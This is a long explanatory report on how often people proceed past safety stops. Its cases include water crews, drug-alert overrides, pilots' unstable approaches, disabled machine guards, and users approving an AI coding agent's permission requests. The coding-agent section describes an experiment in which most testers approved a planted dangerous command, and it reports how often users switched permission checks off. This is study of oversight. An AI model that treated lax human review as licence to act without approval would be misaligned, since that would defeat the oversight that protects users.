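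Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. The focus groups discussed stopping for safety, so people probably recalled the occasions that had felt important and were unlikely to mention something like handing over a leaking meter at the end of a shift. When David Provan, who worked on the gas study, interviewed Havinga for The Safety of Work, he said that his team had never watched anyone make a stop-work decision.

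An observer who watches only a few stops can miss the difficult ones. If one stop in twenty involves a serious argument, someone who watches ten has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no argument, and could easily conclude that stopping is always simple.

The jobs also differed in how easily workers could stop. A water crew could usually give a leak back to the schedulers for another crew to fix the next day. Provan contrasted this with a pilot who decides not to take off in bad weather with 300 passengers on board. Havinga agreed that there were probably many difficult stop-work decisions too, but said he wanted to draw attention to the easy ones that researchers had overlooked. The inspector at Zimmer, who said the crew told him to "try and stop us" when he threatened to hang a hold tag, had no similarly easy option.

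Fear of other people's reactions probably matters most in those contested cases. The gas workers' accounts are good evidence that the fear exists, but not of how many workers have it or how often anyone is punished for stopping. *Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, describes new recruits as uncomfortable about speaking up. In it, Eddie Greer of the Board of Certified Safety Professionals adds that experienced employees may be willing to take risks or may not recognise the danger. These are plausible expert opinions that a survey could test. Researchers would need to select workers at random and ask each of them about the last job they thought unsafe, what they did and how their supervisor reacted. Asking whether people would stop an unsafe job is less useful, because nearly everyone knows they are supposed to say yes.

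The water study covered only six crews, and local supervisors arranged which ones Havinga visited. Five of the six reported an impossible checklist item, but even with a random sample, that result would be compatible with anywhere from 36 to over 99 per cent of the company's crews having the same problem. Supervisors might have chosen crews who were comfortable with a visitor, and those crews might have followed the rules more closely while he was watching. The study also had no second company for comparison and did not measure whether stopping prevented injuries.

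Six crews are enough to show that frequent, undramatic stopping is possible, and how it worked in one company. The details are fairly reliable because Havinga compared the crews' stated reasons with the conditions on site, checked whether crews in similar situations made the same decision, and noted whether a crew stopped soon after it learned the relevant fact. All the reasons he observed passed these checks except a lack of the right tools, which failed because the crew with the blocked pipe had considered handing the job over for that reason and then carried on.

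Andrew Rae co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent, though the second challenges part of the first.

Havinga and colleagues thought the water crews' power to stop work came largely from being the people who could see the state of the job. In *The eyes and ears of the railway*, Fisher and Chung (2025) interviewed train drivers in the United Kingdom about how they judge hazards and respond when management's instructions contradict their expertise. Fisher and Chung also connect the drivers' authority on safety to knowledge gained by doing the work. But a driver cannot hand a moving train to another crew, so this knowledge may not make stopping as easy for drivers as it is for the water crews.

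### Training, pledges and somewhere to send the job

Companies that want more people to stop unsafe work often train them to be assertive. Airlines popularised this approach through crew resource management, which trains crews in teamwork and communication. Its early versions strongly emphasised challenging superiors. According to Havinga and colleagues, some programmes made people more willing to speak up during training exercises, but earlier reviews had not found that crew resource management as a whole improved safety. However, serious accidents are so rare that a real improvement would be difficult to detect.

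The water study gives a more specific reason for doubt. If a checklist item requires a tool that plumbers don't have, an assertive plumber who refuses to start will only pass the same item to the next plumber. Training could help him report the problem, but someone would still have to supply the tool.

Other companies ask workers to sign a pledge that they will stop if conditions are unsafe. Havinga and colleagues point out that this also creates a duty to stop, which lets the company hold workers accountable after an accident. This would be unfair in a company like the one they studied, where nearly every crew faced requirements it thought it could not satisfy. After an accident, a manager could accuse almost anyone of breaking the pledge. Workers who understood this would have a good reason to tick the box and say nothing.

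The gas workers' experience is a reason to keep the written authority, since people can cite it when a colleague disagrees. Having managers promise to take a job back without demanding a justification would probably help more than having workers promise to stop.

Havinga and colleagues suggest three ways to make stopping an ordinary part of work. Companies could involve operators in planning jobs, so that asking for a change is normal. They could teach new staff, as part of the trade, when to hand over a job. They could also give crews an alternative, either by adding instructions to the procedure for when a requirement cannot be met, or by setting up specialist teams to take over certain jobs. The andon cord, associated with Toyota, is a similar idea used in factories. An assembly worker pulls it to call for help with a problem and, if necessary, stop the line.

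The third suggestion has the most direct support, because the crews handed over jobs when they thought someone else could do them better. The study only observed existing practice, so it did not properly test any of the three. A company with many depots could test the third by giving half of them a specialist team and comparing how often crews at each depot hand over hazardous jobs. It should also track how long those jobs then wait. If the specialists are always busy, crews will learn that handing over a job means leaving a customer without water, and they will go back to continuing the work themselves.

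### Stops with the force of law

In Sweden, safety representatives speak for their colleagues on health and safety. The law lets them suspend work that poses a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or health, according to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*. They can do this whether the danger is to employees or hired workers.

Few of the stops at the water company would have qualified as Swedish suspensions, because a leak that needs a bigger crew or a repair that will run past the end of a shift is rarely an immediate threat to life. A yearly count of suspensions would therefore measure something much rarer than the handovers Havinga saw. A low count would be as ambiguous as NASA's counts of anomalies, and could also mean that managers usually fixed the danger as soon as a representative raised it.

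Even the number of people who hold this power is uncertain. Until April 2008, Swedish rules required certain information about safety representatives to be sent to the Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket). For a report to the government, the authority had to use figures from the trade unions (Arbetsmiljöverket, 2024). TCO, a confederation of white-collar unions, reported 24,787 representatives. The figure for LO, the main blue-collar confederation, was 14,164, but this covered only those who had answered a survey. Anyone calculating how often the average representative stops work would have to start from these incomplete totals.

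Norwegian safety representatives can also halt dangerous work. Andersen, Bråten and Huseby (2025), in *Kartlegging av verneombudenes arbeid*, surveyed these representatives as part of a broad study of how they understand their role and deal with managers, union officials and employees. Studying those relationships could help explain why a representative does or does not use the power to halt work.

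A Swedish suspension of work can leave a much better record than a call to the water company's schedulers. Representatives using a template from Pappers' *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024) describe the work, the danger and the likely consequences of continuing, and can propose a remedy. They also state whether they contacted management before the stop, what view management took, and why. Whoever later decides whether the work can restart would know what the danger was and whether anyone disputed it.

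The water crews had less to write. They told the schedulers what the next crew would need and seldom explained the difficulty in detail. Havinga and colleagues suspected that not having to explain was part of what made stopping easy, but they called for more research. If they are right, a company that demands a full written justification for every stop will get better records, but its workers will stop less often. It could avoid much of this trade-off by letting anyone stop a job with a phone call and requiring the person who restarts it to write down what was wrong and what has changed.

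## How often stops are overridden in hospitals, cockpits, factories and coding tools

Havinga had to spend weeks in a truck to learn how often water crews stopped work. Hospitals can get similar information from their prescribing software, which logs every warning and how the doctor responded. Researchers have also estimated how often pilots, factory workers and programmers carry on past a stop. The rates are often above 90 per cent, but they measure different things, and a high rate may mean only that most of the warnings were wrong.

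### Warnings about drugs

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, an unusual dose or a clash with another drug. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Riyadh where all these warnings were soft stops. Between June 2015 and December 2017, doctors overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 warnings, or 95.2 per cent.

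The number of warnings helps to explain this. The software produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Across both hospitals, almost 80 per cent of warnings were for duplicate orders. A doctor who ordered nine milligrams of the blood thinner warfarin as tablets of different strengths could trigger several duplicate warnings for one correct dose.

Other hospitals report lower override rates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review of 23 studies, found rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. In a November 2025 preprint, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings. They also found high override rates, but no consistent measure of "alert fatigue", the usual explanation for them.

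*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in an emergency department overrode 65,616 of 102,887 warnings (63.8 per cent). Residents, who are still in training, overrode 64 per cent and senior faculty 56 per cent, so experience does not always make doctors more dismissive. Doctors also overrode fewer warnings for the most urgent patients (57 per cent) than for the least urgent (69 per cent), which suggests that they were not dismissing every warning automatically.

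### How many overrides were mistakes

In Riyadh, two pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 79 per cent appropriate. The sample contained about as many rare warnings as common ones, so it did not reflect the full set of overrides. Weighting each type of warning by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to about 87 per cent. That would leave roughly 570,000 inappropriate overrides in 31 months. The pharmacists checked only 37 duplicate warnings, however, so the true number could easily be half or twice as large. The study did not measure how many patients were harmed.

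Allergy warnings had the worst results. The pharmacists judged 14 of 37 overrides of ordinary drug-allergy warnings inappropriate. For a separate "new drug allergy" warning, they judged 21 of 37 inappropriate, even though doctors had overridden only about half of these warnings and so evidently took them more seriously than the rest. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false warnings can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also miss the true ones.

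The share of overrides judged to be mistakes varies greatly between studies. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides (32 per cent) inappropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 "very severe" interaction warnings between 2019 and 2021, but pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused half of the warnings. The pharmacists were advising on live prescriptions and may have accepted some choices that a strict reviewer would have judged inappropriate.

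Doctors were much less likely to override a narrower warning about painkillers, aimed at patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain drugs. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37 per cent) between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60 per cent when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before, but 37 of 949 (about 4 per cent) when the patient had not. Doctors therefore treated earlier use as a reason to override the warning, although a patient who had tolerated the drug so far could still be at risk.

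### What doctors write when they must give a reason

The Riyadh software required doctors to choose a reason from a menu each time they overrode a warning. The most common choices were "physician approved override" (43 per cent) and "no overridden reason selected" (38 per cent). About four in five overrides were therefore recorded without an explanation of why the doctor overrode the warning.

Doctors could also type an explanation, and did so for 13,461 overrides, or 0.3 per cent. Alsaidan and colleagues found that 68 per cent of these entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". Some readable entries added little, such as "allowed by doctor".

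This was partly because most of the menu's options stated who had reviewed or approved the order, so doctors often had no way to record a clinical reason without typing it. The primary-care clinicians in the 2013 study had better options, and chose "will monitor as recommended" for 44 per cent of overrides and "will adjust dose as recommended" for 17 per cent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers a hospital in Medina where doctors overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 interaction warnings in 2020. The same two reasons were the most common there, at 33 and 27 per cent.

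A doctor who gives one of these reasons and then does the monitoring has followed the warning's advice, even though the software counts it as an override. High override rates can therefore exaggerate how often doctors ignore warnings. But the reason entered shows only what the doctor intended to do, and it becomes a documented resolution once the test result or new dose is in the patient's record.

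The reason given for another 16 per cent of the overrides in the 2013 study was that the patient had already tolerated the combination. This resembles the argument that the last nine brackets held. It is stronger because it concerns the same patient, but it is still weak evidence about a rare reaction.

Free-text comments can be useful when people write them because they have something to say. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of a blood-pressure warning that appeared 1,243 times, collected 98 comments. Some doctors wrote that another physician was responsible for the problem, that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, or that the warning disrupted their work. A hospital could use these comments to send the warning to the right doctor, which it could not do with an entry such as "physician approved override".

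### When reminders multiply

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive too many warnings to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular warning the longer they have been seeing it. The study covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings from January 2010 to June 2013.

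The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of reminders and almost no drug warnings. Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10 per cent lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

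If extra reminders cause this drop, adding more could leave a clinic with fewer useful responses. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20 per cent of them, or 0.60 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower the rate to 14 per cent and the total accepted to 0.56, and a fifth would lower the total to 0.49. The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2 reminders per visit. But the drop was measured between clinicians, and those who received many reminders may have had patients for whom more of the advice was unsuitable.

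A clinician's first response to a reminder also predicted later ones. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient, they overrode it 88 per cent of the times it reappeared that year, compared with 52 per cent when they had first accepted it. For drug warnings the figures were 99.9 and 58 per cent. This pattern resembles Vaughan's account of an exception becoming a precedent, but a doctor's good reason for overriding a warning will often still apply months later.

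### Landings that should have stopped

Airlines require an approach to be "stable" by a certain height, meaning that the aircraft's speed, descent and position are within set limits. If it is not, the pilots should go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) says that about 96 per cent of approaches are stable and that only around 3 per cent of the unstable ones end in a go-around. In 1,000 approaches, pilots therefore land from about 39 of the 40 that are unstable.

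These pilots are usually ignoring a good warning. ICAO's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a set of slides on the Foundation's work, attributes 48 per cent of runway excursions to unstable approaches. An excursion is when an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway. If 4 per cent of approaches lead to 48 per cent of excursions, an unstable approach is about

(48 / 4) / (52 / 96) ≈ 22

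times as likely to end in one as a stable approach. The two percentages may come from different years and fleets, and bad weather can cause both an unstable approach and an excursion, so 22 is a rough figure. Even so, this comparison includes the approaches that ended safely, which most accident investigations leave out.

Going around could prevent more accidents than the 48 per cent suggests, because pilots can also abandon a landing that goes wrong after a stable approach. The Foundation estimated that going around could have prevented 83 per cent of excursions over a 16-year period, according to Aviation Week's *Checklist*.

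The Flight Safety Foundation commissioned the Presage Group, a consultancy, to find out why pilots continue. In a 2017 briefing paper, the Foundation described the subject as the psychology of "intentional non-compliance", which suggests that failure to notice the problem is not the main difficulty. According to the slides, an effective policy needs managers who manage it, crews who are aware, and a rule that people believe in, and crews' briefings should include accident statistics from time to time. The statistics could help because excursions are too rare for most pilots to learn the danger from experience.

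### Machine guards

A factory worker has to disable an interlock to get past it, for instance by removing a switch or bridging its contacts. This takes more effort than dismissing a warning, but German safety experts think it is common.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports on 940 questionnaires from inspectors and safety engineers. On average, respondents estimated that metalworking companies had permanently disabled 14 per cent of protective devices and temporarily disabled another 23 per cent. A press release on the project from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, gave the 37 per cent total as a share of all stationary industrial machines, rather than of protective devices in metalworking companies.

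The researchers also examined 202 actual cases. In many, the guard blocked the operator's view of the process while they were setting up a machine or clearing a fault. Some machines had modes that nobody could use without tampering. The guard protected against a real danger but prevented necessary work. The water crews faced a similar problem with checklist items they thought impossible. Machine operators rated the danger lower than inspectors did, and often suffered no consequences from working faster without the guard.

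Most of the machines were recent models, so replacing old equipment would not have solved the problem. Some suppliers explained how to defeat the guard and provided the tools.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that companies had disabled safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, 10 per cent permanently and 17.2 per cent for particular tasks. In woodworking and metalworking the total was 39.6 per cent. These figures are for machines, whereas the earlier 37 per cent was for devices, so comparing them doesn't show that tampering increased. For example, if a machine has three devices and each has an independent 15 per cent chance of being disabled, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one is disabled.

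Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a manager knew about the tampering. Where managers tolerated it, an estimated 33 per cent of machines were affected, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. Respondents from companies that tolerated tampering were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by it (36.8 against 17.9 per cent). Managers probably influence their workers, but some of the difference could have other causes. Tampering and managers' tolerance of it were both more common in small companies, and respondents who knew what managers tolerated may also have known more about what happened on the shop floor.

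### Permission requests in coding tools

Claude Code is an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Each request pauses the work until the user responds. Approval is the normal way to end the pause, and it is comparable to an override only if the user approves without checking the request.

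Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests early in 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published both figures to promote an automated alternative to these requests, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. A high approval rate doesn't establish this, since most commands are safe. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve, although they may reject a plan for its style or scope.

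Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command, and the other 910 approved it. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but they also knew they were being evaluated.

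Approval rates also leave out requests that users have switched off. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can control most of the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with requests switched off. A user who switches requests off no longer approves anything, so the approval rate could fall as fewer people review commands. A hospital's override rate would also fall if it turned off its most frequently overridden warnings, although in that case the change might be an improvement.

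Experienced users gave Claude more freedom but also interrupted it more. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study of February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this share rose with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as republished by The Greek Courier, adds that users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, compared with around 9 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users may have replaced a check before every action with general supervision, rather than given up on checking. Anthropic also notes that some of them may simply have changed the default settings to suit themselves.

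### Similar rates, different mistakes

The table compares the main figures. "Proceeded" includes both overrides and ordinary approvals.

| Setting | How often people proceeded | Evidence on whether they should have |
|---|---|---|
| Drug warnings, Riyadh, 2015–2017 (Alsaidan and colleagues) | 95.2% of 4,446,730 warnings | Pharmacists judged 79% of 307 sampled overrides appropriate |
| "Very severe" drug interactions, one teaching hospital, 2019–2021 | 88.2% of 38,409 warnings | Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed |
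| Unstable approaches, airline industry, published 2017 (Flight Safety Foundation) | About 97% | Roughly 22 times the excursion risk of a stable approach |
| Machine guards, Germany, 2020–2022 (DGUV) | 27.2% of machines, by experts' estimates | Half of respondents knew of an accident or near miss caused by tampering |
| Claude Code requests, 2026 (Anthropic) | 97% | Unknown, but most commands are probably safe |
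| Planted dangerous command, 2026 (Anthropic) | 86.4% of 1,053 testers | Every approval was a mistake |

The pilots and the Riyadh doctors proceeded at almost the same rate, but most of the doctors' overrides were probably right, whereas the pilots were taking a much higher risk than on a normal landing. By the same calculation as for hold tags, even if only 3.2 per cent of overrides are mistakes, stopping is still worthwhile when the harm from a mistake would be more than about 31 times the harm from stopping.

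### Which figures can show erosion

Most of these figures describe a group at one time, so they cannot show whether its members once took the stop more seriously. *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) gives the same 97 per cent for pilots as the 2017 report, but both come from the same project, so the match does not show that the rate held steady. The two German surveys asked different people different questions. In the newer one, 57 per cent of respondents thought tampering had become less common over the previous ten years, and 18.5 per cent thought it had become more common.

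Ancker and colleagues came closest to a proper test of desensitisation, following 46 clinicians' responses to six new reminders that each ran for at least six months. Only for a flu vaccination reminder did acceptance start high and then fall, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. This is evidence against rapid desensitisation to a new reminder. But a typical clinician in the study already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and may have become less responsive to reminders in general before the new ones arrived.

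The same paper cites an earlier trial with the opposite result. Doctors received alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50 to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Ignoring a recruitment alert does not usually endanger a patient, so doctors might tire of it sooner than they would of an allergy warning. There was no similar decline in responses to the painkiller warning, and its yearly override rate stayed between 34 and 40 per cent from 2020 to 2024. But the yearly totals do not track individual doctors, so newcomers who heeded the warning could have hidden a decline among their colleagues.

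Anthropic's figures on experienced users are also hard to interpret, because people who kept using the product for hundreds of sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

In the experiment with the planted command, about 17 per cent of testers refused it early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did so after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like erosion within a few hours, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Planting one command early and another late would allow a comparison within the same person, although anyone who caught the first would probably look out for the second.

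## Experiments on near misses and false alarms

Experimenters can control who hears about a near miss and how often an alarm is false. When researchers counted overrides by doctors and pilots, nobody controlled these conditions, so any change in behaviour could have had several causes.

The near-miss experiments test whether people count a harmless outcome as a success, feel safer and take a bigger risk next time, which is one link in the theory of normalised deviance. The false-alarm experiments test another explanation, that people stop responding to a warning because it is so often wrong.

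### Judging a lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or a near miss in which luck helped avert failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed. NASA staff and students both did this, so working in a high-risk organisation did not remove the tendency.

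This experiment tests whether people count a lucky outcome as a success when they judge someone else's work. Judging that work is often an organisation's best chance to correct a bad habit. If a technician fits a tagged bracket and it barely holds, his supervisor could ask why he ignored the tag. A supervisor who thinks like the participants would instead give him a good appraisal, and the technician would learn that ignoring the tag was acceptable. Dillon and Tinsley call this a lost opportunity to learn for both the manager and the organisation.

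It is less clear which ratings were wrong. If the manager's decisions were equally good in all three versions, only luck separated them and a fair judge would have rated them the same. The participants may have been too harsh on the failure as well as too generous to the near miss. An organisation that responded only by punishing near misses would give people a reason to hide them.

### Feeling safer without changing the odds

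The second set of studies looked at what people do after learning about a near miss. In a computer task, participants chose daily operations for a vehicle and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. Students also read about the payoffs they could receive. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups data on past failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses.

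People with near-miss information chose a riskier option because the risk felt lower, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish perceived risk, meaning how dangerous something feels, from the risk a person would calculate. They speculate that the feeling comes from associations with past events and the calculation from applying rules.

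They also considered whether participants were sensibly updating their estimates. A few harmless outcomes should change an estimate very little when someone already has good data. If 10 of 100 earlier trips ended in failure, three more trips without a failure would lower the rate from 10 to 9.7 per cent, which is rarely enough to justify a much riskier choice.

This result fits only part of the theory. In Starbuck and Milliken's account of fine-tuning, repeated success changes people's beliefs about the chance of future success, whereas these participants could take more risk without changing their stated odds. The engineers Vaughan studied also built formal arguments for accepting damage, which differs from merely feeling comfortable with it. The experiment therefore supports a related process that could operate alongside the ones Starbuck, Milliken and Vaughan describe.

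It also suggests that an auditor would learn more by asking what a crew would do with the next misdrilled bracket, or by watching what they do with it, than by asking how often such brackets crack. A crew that has already fitted nine might still give the correct figure.

### Two readings of the same escape

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Those who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions.

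The study used three situations: a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and a deep-water oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. The pattern appeared in groups with different amounts of real experience of the hazards. Tinsley and colleagues limited the term "near miss" to good outcomes that depended on chance. They excluded disasters averted by last-minute action, so a technician who spots a cracked bracket just before launch has not had a near miss by their definition.

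Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" from "vulnerable" near misses. In one of her examples, a house escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner could conclude that the house is in a safe place, or that it would have been destroyed if the trees had grown a few metres away. She thinks the two readings affect how dangerous the event seems more than how likely people think it is.

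After the shuttle's nozzle joint was damaged in 1985, Mulloy took the secondary O-ring's survival as a reason to expect it to hold again, while Boisjoly took the damage as a warning about the field joints. The experiments make it plausible that these interpretations led the two men towards different decisions, although Mulloy also had test data and a schedule to consider.

A calculation shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose 10 per cent of brackets come from a weak batch. On each flight, a weak bracket has a 20 per cent chance of breaking, a 20 per cent chance of cracking but holding, and a 60 per cent chance of coming back undamaged. A sound bracket never breaks and has a 1 per cent chance of cracking. Now suppose one bracket comes back cracked but unbroken.

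| What the record says | Chance that the bracket came from the weak batch |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| "Bracket held" | 8% |
| "Bracket cracked but held" | 69% |

Both entries are true, but the shorter one makes the batch look slightly safer, while the longer one is reason to stop the next flight. Someone who reads "bracket held" and relaxes has reasoned correctly from an incomplete record. Some apparent complacency after near misses could therefore come from how the events were recorded, without any error of judgement by later readers.

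Dillon and Tinsley co-wrote both of these papers and an earlier one with Cronin. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011) argues that information about past escapes from harm can wrongly lower people's sense of risk. The idea has held up in several settings, but the same group ran the tests. A replication by researchers with no stake in the theory would add more evidence than another hurricane scenario from this team.

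### Alarms that are often wrong

Unlike a near miss, a false alarm involves no real danger. The usual worry is the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms ignore a true one.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true, depending on the condition. The alarms had three levels of urgency, with green, yellow or red lights and sounds from civilian cockpits.

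About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms. The other 10 per cent or so responded either to every alarm or to none.

Psychologists call the common strategy probability matching. It usually works poorly for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. The table shows the expected results for 100 alarms, counting a response as correct if the person acts on a true alarm or ignores a false one.

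| True alarms | Correct if acting on all | Correct if ignoring all | Correct if matching | True alarms missed by matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 75 | About 63 | About 19 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 75 | 25 | About 63 | About 19 |

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true never works better than the better of two simple strategies, responding to every alarm or to none. Matching is even worse when a missed alarm could kill someone, because responding to every alarm may then be worthwhile even if three-quarters are false. The students had some reason to match, since each response took attention away from their main task. Responding to some of the alarms would also let a person find out whether the alarm had become more reliable.

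In the earlier example, 18 of 214 holds were on hazardous jobs. A crew that treated hold tags in this way, matching that rate without looking at the jobs, would stop for 18 of the 214 holds and could expect to catch only one or two of the 18 hazards.

The experiment shows that people respond less often to unreliable alarms, but this is not necessarily erosion. A student who responds to a quarter of the alarms because a quarter are true has adjusted to the alarm's reliability. If the researchers made the alarm more reliable, she should respond more often. Someone who had grown used to ignoring it might take much longer to change, or might not change at all. An experiment could distinguish adjustment from erosion by making the alarm more reliable halfway through and measuring how quickly people started responding more often.

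### Controllers who acted before the alert

Working air traffic controllers behaved differently. Their computers issue a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar tracks and controllers' behaviour around 495 of these alerts. The study was observational, so the researchers did not set the false-alarm rate.

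Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 per cent. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that controllers did not respond to, but there was no evidence that these were true alerts. Controllers there were no slower to respond, and they had often already changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same research, gives slightly different figures of 497 alerts, 47 per cent of them false. It adds that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft actually coming too close.

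The controllers' results most likely differ from those of the student experiment because controllers can check an alert against the radar. They can ignore a false alert because they know it is false, whereas someone matching probabilities knows only how often the alarm is wrong. A careful crew that measures the hole in every tagged bracket is in the same position as the controllers. Training and the obvious stakes may also have helped.

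The study is weaker evidence that false alarms are harmless everywhere. It covered only five facilities, and with five data points a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect across them. The false-alarm rate was also modest compared with the 92 per cent in the hold example, or with the drug warnings that doctors override more than nine times in ten.

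When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers were less likely to act on an alert about it, but more likely to rely on the system to warn them. These tendencies can coexist because acting on a warning, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) calls compliance, differs from trusting the absence of one, which it calls reliance. According to the paper, false alarms reduce compliance and missed dangers reduce reliance, and the data tend to support this.

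The same distinction applies to hold tags. A crew might ignore most tags because they are usually unnecessary but still assume that any bracket without a tag is good.

In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), experts reviewed a set of conflict alerts and classed nearly all of them, 313, as false. Misaligned position data from different sensors was partly responsible. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said the false alerts had increased their workload, and 10 said they had become less aware of the traffic situation.

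These are controllers' own reports, and almost none of the alerts were true, so the study could not show whether false alerts made controllers miss more true ones. The manuscript *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) says only that frequent false alerts might produce a cry-wolf effect. Because conflict alerts in this system share a sound with other alarms, such an effect could also lead controllers to ignore a different, more accurate warning. A factory that uses the same red tag for missing paperwork and for cracked metal runs a similar risk.

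Evidence on evacuations also suggests that false alarms do not simply produce a cry-wolf effect. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year and, according to Dillon, found that the unnecessary evacuation had played only a minor role. However, this was a single false alarm, and people who had evacuated for ten storms that missed might have decided differently.

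### From one decision to an organisation

Most of these experiments measure what one person does in a single session, while normalisation of deviance is thought to happen to groups over months or years. A small effect on one decision could grow or fade over that time.

Suppose a technician has a 20 per cent chance of overriding a hold, and one harmless override raises the odds of the next by 5 per cent. If every later override has the same effect, the chance will be 74 per cent after 50 overrides. If each has half the effect of the one before, the chance will never rise above 22 per cent. An experiment that measures only one decision would give the same result in both cases.

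Organisations also contain people and routines that experiments on individuals leave out. A new employee may copy a habit without experiencing any of the near misses that created it, and a review board may cite its own earlier decisions as precedents. Both could make the drift worse than it is in the laboratory. But an organisation may also have a colleague who objects or an inspector who notices, while a participant in an experiment sits alone at a screen. Tinsley has also written that dysfunctional leadership, as well as basic psychology, sometimes explains why organisations fail to learn from near misses.

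Dillon identifies group decisions as the natural next subject for research. If some members of a group have had a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one, nobody knows which experience will dominate when they discuss them. The situation was similar on the eve of the Challenger launch, when people who interpreted the same O-ring damage differently had to agree on a recommendation.

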